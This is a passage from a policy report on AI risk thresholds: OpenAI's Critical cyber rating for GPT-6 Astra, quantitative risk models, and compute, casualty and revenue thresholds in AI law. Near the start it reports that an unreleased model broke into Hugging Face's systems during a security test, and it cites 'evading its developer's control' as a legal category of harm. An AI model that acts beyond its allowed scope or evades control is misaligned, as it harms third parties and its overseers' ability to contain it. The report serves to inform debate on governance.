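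| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The threshold was not the only reason for the two-week pause in training, and an earlier security incident may have contributed more. During a cybersecurity test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The August announcement cited both this incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the pause specifically to the incident.

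Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on how one reads the rule. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and it did not require OpenAI to publish them or get outside approval. If the August security requirements amounted to a Critical standard, any work that met them could continue. One could also argue that the rule applied only once OpenAI had decided, on 1 September, that Astra was Critical, but this fits badly with its practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

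On a stricter reading, a halt should have stopped all development of the model until OpenAI had written the missing standard. The August and September announcements describe many individual controls but do not present them as that standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached these levels. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI had therefore released its first Critical model before finishing the rules for training such models.

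### Why OpenAI released the model

The framework allows OpenAI to release even a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, the company trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that can stop a task. It also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

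The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, says the model resists attempts to get around its safeguards much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good reason to think the new safeguards are an improvement. But it doesn't show that they are enough for a model that is also much better at hacking, because the framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

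AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, had pointed out that a standard of "sufficiently" minimising the risk tells the reader very little, because it would be right for any dangerous capability. OpenAI can reply that a precise standard would be premature when attackers keep changing their methods. But the decision to release Astra less than four weeks after the first warning depended on OpenAI's own reading of "sufficiently".

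### How strong the evidence was

Deciding that Astra had reached the Critical level also took judgement, even though there is far better evidence about cyber capabilities than about biological ones. Testers can safely let a model attack real software in a closed laboratory to see whether the attack works, but nobody can safely test a biological weapon that way.

OpenAI's experts supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used web browser and an operating system, but gave it no ideas. Within two days, the model found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. It first succeeded against a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts had it try again on the official release, where it also succeeded. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra had successfully attacked real browsers, phones and databases but had not broken into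 any fully hardened target.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the testers used different targets and conditions. But the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI chose the higher rating, although a sceptic could have used Irregular's result to argue for the lower one, which would have required less of the company.

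Three months after the release, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its own evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of Astra and its successor on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, which, unlike earlier simulations, had no deliberate way in. Both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded. The test therefore separated the models at the same point as OpenAI's rating had.

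The models had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. This was the right way to test what the models could do, but it did not show whether the safeguards were strong enough to justify releasing the models.

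## From a risk limit to a capability threshold: the calculation

OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm, but it had never said how much risk could remain. Koessler and colleagues propose settling that amount first and working out from it what a model has to be able to do before it is too dangerous. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a risk limit, such as a number of expected deaths a year.
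2. Build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step.
3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. This becomes the capability threshold.
4. Attach safeguards that would bring the risk from such a model back under the limit.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model. They consider risk limits more principled because the limits refer directly to harm, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release. Testers can check within days or weeks whether a model has a given capability, but nobody can observe whether it has raised the yearly chance of an epidemic. If the estimates improve, risk limits should arguably play a more direct part.

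An estimate can be useful for setting the threshold even if it is distrusted, although any error in it carries over. A company that sets a threshold well in advance has time to show critics its assumptions, and has no finished product whose release depends on the answer. It can also move the threshold if other evidence suggests that the estimate is wrong.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that people attempt a certain kind of biological attack 20 times a year, that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people on average, and that a regulator will accept at most 100 additional expected deaths a year from a new model. If the model affects only the chance that an attempt succeeds, then:

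largest allowed increase = 100 ÷ (20 × 10,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points

The developer still has to turn this into something it can test. Suppose that, without AI, 1 per cent of those who try can do the laboratory work, and 10 per cent of these complete all the other steps. One attempt in 1,000, or 0.10 per cent, then succeeds. The model is allowed to raise this to 0.15 per cent. It would do so by raising the share who can do the laboratory work from 1 to 1.5 per cent, so anything above 1.5 per cent crosses the capability threshold.

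Nobody knows the exact number of attempts, so the table also shows results for 2 and 200 attempts. The last column gives roughly how many volunteers a trial would need in each of two groups, one with the model and one without, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

| Attempts a year | Allowed increase in the chance of success | Share who can do the laboratory work may rise from 1% to | Volunteers needed in each group |
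|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 points | 6% | 210 |
| 20 | 0.05 points | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 200 | 0.005 points | 1.05% | 640,000 |

The regulator's limit is the same in every row. With 2 attempts a year, a large trial could show whether a model had crossed the threshold. With 20, the trial would be impractical, and the developer would have to rely on quicker tests that provide less evidence about real attacks.

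The choice of figure depends on how cautious to be, so using the middle row is not neutral. If 2, 20 and 200 attempts are equally likely, the average is 74, and the allowed increase falls to about 0.014 points. To stay within the limit even in the worst of the three cases, a developer has to use 0.005 points.

A model could also lead more people to try. If the number of attempts rises from 20 to 30 and the chance of success stays at 1 in 1,000, expected deaths rise from 200 to 300 a year. That uses up the whole allowance, even though the model hasn't made any attacker more competent.

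The same arithmetic gives a target for the safeguards. A model that would raise the chance of success by 0.2 points without safeguards would add 400 expected deaths a year, so the safeguards would have to prevent at least three-quarters of them. SaferAI, a research organisation, recommends in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that companies pair each capability threshold with such a target.

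### Where the inputs come from

Incident data can show how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, but even for common crimes the totals differ widely. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024. An estimate from early 2026 put cybercrime damage worldwide at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the first figure as a lower bound, since it includes only reported losses, and the second as a rough guide, since it also counts spending on defence. A model that increased the damage by 1 per cent would add $166 million in damage a year by the first figure and $5 billion by the second.

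Human trials compare people who have a model with people who have only older tools, such as internet search. They are the most direct way to measure how much a model helps with a given step, but they can't show how many people would want to attack anyone.

Experts have to estimate most of the rest. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that American nuclear regulators also use expert estimates. A common procedure is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The discussion can correct misunderstandings, but they can still agree on a wrong number.

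### An estimate for bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that one person or a very small group would cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London. The model has six inputs:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make the virus
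- what share the authorities would catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then asked what would happen if AI systems crossed a two-part threshold. To cross it, AI help must enable an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates in a randomised trial to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel must rate attack plans made with AI help as "satisfactory". Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, reviewed the work and gave their own figures. The brackets show 90 per cent ranges.

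| | Before the threshold | After it, without new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

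In Righetti's estimates, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not trained biologists, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try.

The reviewers' figures are close to Righetti's, but this is only mildly reassuring because the reviewers filled in the same model after reading the same report, and would probably share any mistake in the model's structure. The model also covers only one route to harm, leaving out state weapons programmes and attacks with anthrax. If AI could also help to discover dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate rises to 50,000 deaths a year. A company that compared only the 14,000 figure with a limit on all biological risk would be too lenient.

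Anterola and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the evidence on biological risk was too weak to support a numerical threshold. They wanted a minimum standard that auditors could apply to every company, and such a standard needs stronger evidence than an estimate meant to inform a debate.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

There is more data on cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

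expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers with little or no AI, using case studies and reports on real attackers. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a system that could solve particular tasks from two public tests, Cybench and BountyBench. These estimates link a test score to an amount of harm, which the companies' pass marks don't do.

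The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part in a Delphi study of one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to give 50 estimates. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total risk.

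In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimate fell. The simulated experts' estimates reflected the possibility that AI tools might mislead such skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original data, which lowered the average, so part of the fall may have come from the method.

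For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a far larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps compound when a model multiplies its factors. If three quantities are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 97 per cent lower. The humans also made mistakes. One put the number of attackers with AI at a third of the number without it, apparently having overlooked the starting value.

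Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The more useful result for now is that the human experts, too, disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. In the invented example, changing one such quantity, the number of attempts, moved the threshold by a factor of a hundred.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best systems at the time, solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks. Once newer systems can solve nearly all of them, a risk model based on Cybench will produce nearly the same estimate for each system.

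Other researchers have tried to improve the method. Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. With a multiplier of 3, the allowance of 0.05 points in the example would fall to about 0.017. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of each event depends on other events and let analysts update the whole estimate when new evidence arrives.

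None of these has become standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and give each a probability, but no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system because people can use it for almost anything. A limit on its total risk is therefore harder to check than a limit on one scenario.

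### Added risk compared with what?

Most of these calculations concern marginal risk, so they need a baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal rather than total risk, since a developer should not be held responsible for all cybercrime. They want the increase expressed in absolute numbers, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they point out that the right baseline is often unclear. It could be a world with or without current AI systems, and it might or might not include the company's own earlier models.

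The choice can determine whether a model passes. In the earlier example with 20 attempts a year, suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the chance of success by 0.04 points.

| Latest model | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Added deaths a year, compared with the previous model | Added deaths a year, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | | |
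| A | 0.14% | 80 | 80 |
| B | 0.18% | 80 | 160 |
| C | 0.22% | 80 | 240 |
| D | 0.26% | 80 | 320 |
| E | 0.30% | 80 | 400 |

All five developers stay within the limit of 100 if each compares its model with the one before, but only the first does if they compare their models with a world without AI. By the last model, the total risk has tripled. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and recommends that developers say which baseline they use.

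*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 allowed for some form of comparison with rivals' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce this publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

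The argument for this is sensible. If attackers can already use model E, a sixth developer that restricts a similar model may prevent very little harm, while its legitimate customers lose a useful product. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models and recommends lighter measures for those well below the frontier.

However, Williams and colleagues show that the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The argument fails for accidents such as harmful medical advice, because more people get hurt as more people use unsafe models. A company also has to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial reason to think poorly of them.

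Some European transport rules also compare a new system with existing ones, but require it to be at least as safe, which keeps risk from rising. When AI developers use a rival's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing their own, the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. Several small increases in risk can have the same effect more slowly, which the Frontier Model Forum has called "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes basing open-weight releases on such comparisons as a "slippery slope".

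A fixed baseline from before modern AI would expose the accumulated risk, but it doesn't determine how to divide the allowance. If five AI developers split the 100 deaths equally, as aviation regulators do with possible failures, each could raise the chance of success by 0.01 points, and a sixth would have no allowance unless the others gave up some of theirs. A fixed baseline could also block a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. It is therefore better for judging whether the total risk has become intolerable, while a comparison with existing models is better for judging what one company's restraint would achieve.

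### The dispute about false precision

An estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year looks like a measurement, even though its 90 per cent range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Critics of such figures worry that officials and executives will remember the middle number and forget the range. A company that wants to release a model can also choose inputs that favour release. In the invented example, assuming 2 attempts a year instead of 200 makes the threshold a hundred times looser, and an outsider would struggle to prove the assumption wrong.

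SaferAI replies that a company can't avoid the problem by leaving out the numbers, because every capability threshold implies some tolerance for risk. Its staff say they have often had conversations in which one person calls a threshold too dangerous because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of this at about 5 per cent, and finds it acceptable because holding back seems at least as risky. They disagree about whether to accept at least 50,000 expected deaths, but without the numbers they might have thought they were disagreeing about a technical threshold.

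This is a good reason for companies to state their limits, but it doesn't make the estimates better. SaferAI points out that nuclear risk estimates were also poor at first, and improved because publishing them invited criticism. AI estimates may improve more slowly, since reactors run for decades and produce operating data, whereas developers replace their models within months.

An estimate also needs to be more precise when it is close to the limit. Suppose a company adopted Righetti's trial result as its threshold and had no other safeguards. On Righetti's central estimates, a model just short of the threshold could add almost 12,000 expected deaths a year. If the limit were 100, this threshold would be far too lax even if the estimate were ten times too high. If the limit were 10,000, the same error would change whether the threshold met the limit, so the company would need better evidence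 before relying on the calculation.

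## Numbers written into AI law

Legislators have so far written simple quantities into AI law: the computation used to train a model, the revenue of the company that trained it, and the number of casualties or dollars of damage. Computation and revenue determine who has legal duties, while casualties and damage determine which risks those duties cover. Koessler and colleagues propose a more complex approach, in which legislators would start from a risk limit and work back to a dangerous capability. Neither the European Union nor California sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must stop.

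### Two lines for training computation

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a short piece of text it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which a model with twice as many parameters would exceed if trained on the same data.

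The EU's figure came out of the final negotiations on the AI Act in December 2023. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had resisted. The compromise gave most such models light duties and reserved heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission explained at the time that 10<sup>25</sup> captured the most advanced models, which were OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces, also defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The number therefore reflects where the frontier was in 2023, rather than an estimate of where the danger becomes serious.

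Crossing the line only creates a presumption that a model presents systemic risks. The provider has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and can then argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the line because of its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use. Because officials can correct errors in both directions, a rough number does less damage.

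President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The order gave no reason for the figure, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined a better test. It also set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a specialised model could be dangerous with far less computation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

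California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both adopted the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations after the order itself had ended. The RAISE Act also repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", as the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shows. Legislators made a stopgap into a standard by repeating it, much as safety regulators seem to have copied the risk limit of one in a million from one another.

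| | EU AI Act | US executive order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Main duties above it | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Report training plans and test results to the government | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Who can change it | The Commission, unless the Parliament or member governments object | The Commerce Department | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
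| Status in December 2026 | In force | Revoked | In force since 1 January 2026 |

California counts the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A model that took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to fine-tune therefore exceeds the law's threshold, although neither stage would on its own.

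The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Act's two examples of relevant changes, as quoted by ai-act-law.eu, are "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". These can justify opposite changes to the threshold. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would be matched two years later by one that took about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Legislators who want to keep covering models of that ability would have to lower the threshold. But cheaper hardware lets more companies cross a fixed threshold with models well behind the best, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant only for the leaders.

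David Sacks, a technology investor, made the second argument in October 2026 about a draft federal bill from Anthropic that uses 10<sup>25</sup>. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also favoured this side. It required a Commerce Department official to keep the threshold where it would catch the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms, but allowed the official only to raise it. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to lower the threshold itself.

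### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

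Britain's safety regulator also chose 50 deaths as a reference point, but paired it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law gives a number of deaths but no frequency. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves whether a risk is "material", whether they put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

The figures changed from bill to bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

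| Bill | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |

Two analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee show the casualty figure for SB 53 falling from 100 to 50. The lower figure covers smaller incidents, but another change narrowed the definition. The earlier draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, but the final text counts only harm from a single incident. If one group used a model to carry out ten linked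 attacks that each killed 20 people, the 200 deaths would have met the draft's definition but might not meet the law's.

The change also altered the definition's implied exchange rate between casualties and money. If 100 casualties are as serious as $1 billion in damage, each casualty corresponds to $10 million; with 50 casualties, each corresponds to $20 million. Any law that triggers the same duty at either a number of people or a sum of money implies such a rate, though legislators may never have thought of it that way.

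Meeting the definition had much weaker consequences after the veto. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. A low casualty figure is easier to agree on when it determines only what a company must write about.

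Anthropic's draft bill uses almost the same numbers for a very different purpose. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account of the leaked text. The government could not block a model likely to kill 40 people. If officials or courts read "imminent" strictly, it also could not block one likely to kill thousands in a few years' time.

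Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The objection has merit even if 50 is a good figure for SB 53. A definition that leaves some risks out of a company's report does limited harm, but the same definition could prevent the government from acting in an emergency.

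### From training costs to revenue

SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, a condition Wiener added to reassure start-ups. Newsom vetoed the bill, and he argued in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers five to eight companies. The revenue test protects start-ups from compliance costs but does not address the danger Newsom had described. The new law did address his stronger objection, which was to the earlier bill's reach, by covering fewer companies and imposing lighter duties.

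New York then moved towards California's numbers. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to replace that test with $500 million in revenue and to lower the penalties (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Lawmakers made the changes in 2026, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

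Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that matching definitions may make it easier for companies to comply in several states. Hochul also had less room to go further than California, because eight days before she signed the bill President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. But New York will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

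Revenue shows what a company can afford, which is relevant to how much paperwork a state can reasonably demand, but it is a poor sign of what the company's models can do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead covered developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The table applies both tests to three invented companies that have each trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup>.

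| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | "Large" in California and New York | "Large" under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established software company | $2 billion | $6 billion | $400 million | Yes | No |
| Start-up with a new product | $40 million | $60 million | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| Start-up with nothing on sale | $0 | $0 | $3 billion | No | No |

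The last company might have the most capable model of the three. In California it would still have to publish a report when it released the model, but it would not need a safety framework. The simplest fix would be to count only spending, but a company that spent billions on AI before it had any customers would then face the full duties.

### Europe asks companies to justify their own limits

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it doesn't define how much may remain. The Commission left the detail to a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety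 and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter asks a developer to go through the following steps for each systemic risk, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation:

1. Define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached.
2. Explain why a model in a given tier, with its safeguards, would pose an acceptable risk.
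3. Allow a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.
4. Continue developing or selling the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable by these criteria.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk became too high once more than 1.5 per cent of would-be attackers could do the laboratory work. A developer using the Code might set a tier boundary there but act at 1.2 per cent, in case its trial had missed some of the model's abilities. It would have to defend both numbers to the AI Office. A company following SB 53 has to publish its thresholds but doesn't need anyone to agree with them.

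The Code lets each developer fit its risk tiers to its own models and tests, and officials don't have to pick a number for a technology they know less well than the companies do. But two developers can justify very different levels of risk, and the Code sets no common limit for judging which of them is too lenient.

If the AI Office disagrees with a developer's judgement, the Commission can take increasingly forceful steps. It can demand documents, then test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can open a formal dialogue and make any promises the developer offers there legally binding. If its tests raise serious concerns about systemic risk, it can order the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever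 is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

The Act's timetable starts the duties on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later. These powers are much stronger than California's, but the Commission could find it difficult to use them to challenge a risk tier. It would have to show that a company's own criteria were inadequate, whereas a nuclear regulator can compare an operator's estimate with a published goal. The company could also ask the EU's courts to review the decision.

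### Who would set the thresholds in the federal bills

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI in early December 2026, but the government was influencing releases. OpenAI had limited one launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the Trump administration gave it the "green light" to release GPT-5.6 broadly, according to the Center for American Progress. No statute specified how dangerous a model had to be before the government should object.

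Three proposals would write this relationship into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would decide what counts as too dangerous.

| Proposal | Who would set the safety thresholds | Who would test models | Stage |
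|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, when it decides whether to approve each model | Independent organisations | Senate bill, announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, through binding safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

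The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Under the July text, large developers would choose their own risk thresholds, within federal rules on what a safety framework must cover. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defined this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

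This is a cost-benefit test, and it could permit a great deal of risk. To use invented values, if an assessor put a model's benefits at $500 billion a year and each life at $10 million, the benefits would outweigh any expected death toll below 50,000 a year. British safety regulation also weighs costs against benefits, but it sets an upper limit on risk that large benefits ordinarily can't override. The July definition had no such limit. It also left assessors to estimate the benefits, which may be as uncertain as the risks and which the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

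Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, with outside organisations supplying the test results. A licensing system can work without a published threshold because officials can judge each model separately. But this would make it harder for developers to predict decisions and for outsiders to check that officials treated companies alike.

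The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in taking the choice away from companies. When its three sponsors released an outline in November, one of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would require models to meet government safety standards. Federal officials could also require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. A company might still propose the figure under this wording, but it could no longer decide whether to have one.

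This is close to what a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for in September. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for the government rather than companies to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards. But the SAFE AI Act would leave the hardest choices to officials after Congress had voted. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and until then developers would largely keep using their own thresholds. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

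## Changing a threshold after it has been set

Until Congress passes a law on frontier AI, American developers will mostly use thresholds they wrote themselves and can rewrite. Some revision is necessary, since a number that nobody updates becomes outdated, like the American poverty line, which is still based on a food budget from the 1960s. But a company that is about to cross a threshold can also avoid the consequences by moving it.

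### Four ways to revise a number

Some numbers update automatically, as the American poverty line does when consumer prices rise. This keeps politicians out of each update but preserves any mistake in the original number.

Other institutions review their numbers on fixed dates. The public groups behind Britain's Minimum Income Standard write new lists of what households need every four years, whether or not anyone has complained about the old ones. A fixed date stops an institution from timing a change to suit itself.

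An outside authority can also change a threshold. British ministers relaxed the Low Pay Commission's remit for the 2027 wage, and they raised NICE's threshold to keep a promise in a trade deal. Both bodies had to work with the changes. Outside authorities may have interests of their own, such as avoiding tariffs.

Under most AI safety frameworks, the company that has to obey a threshold also decides whether to change it. The company usually knows best why the old threshold worked badly, but it also gains the most from a looser one.

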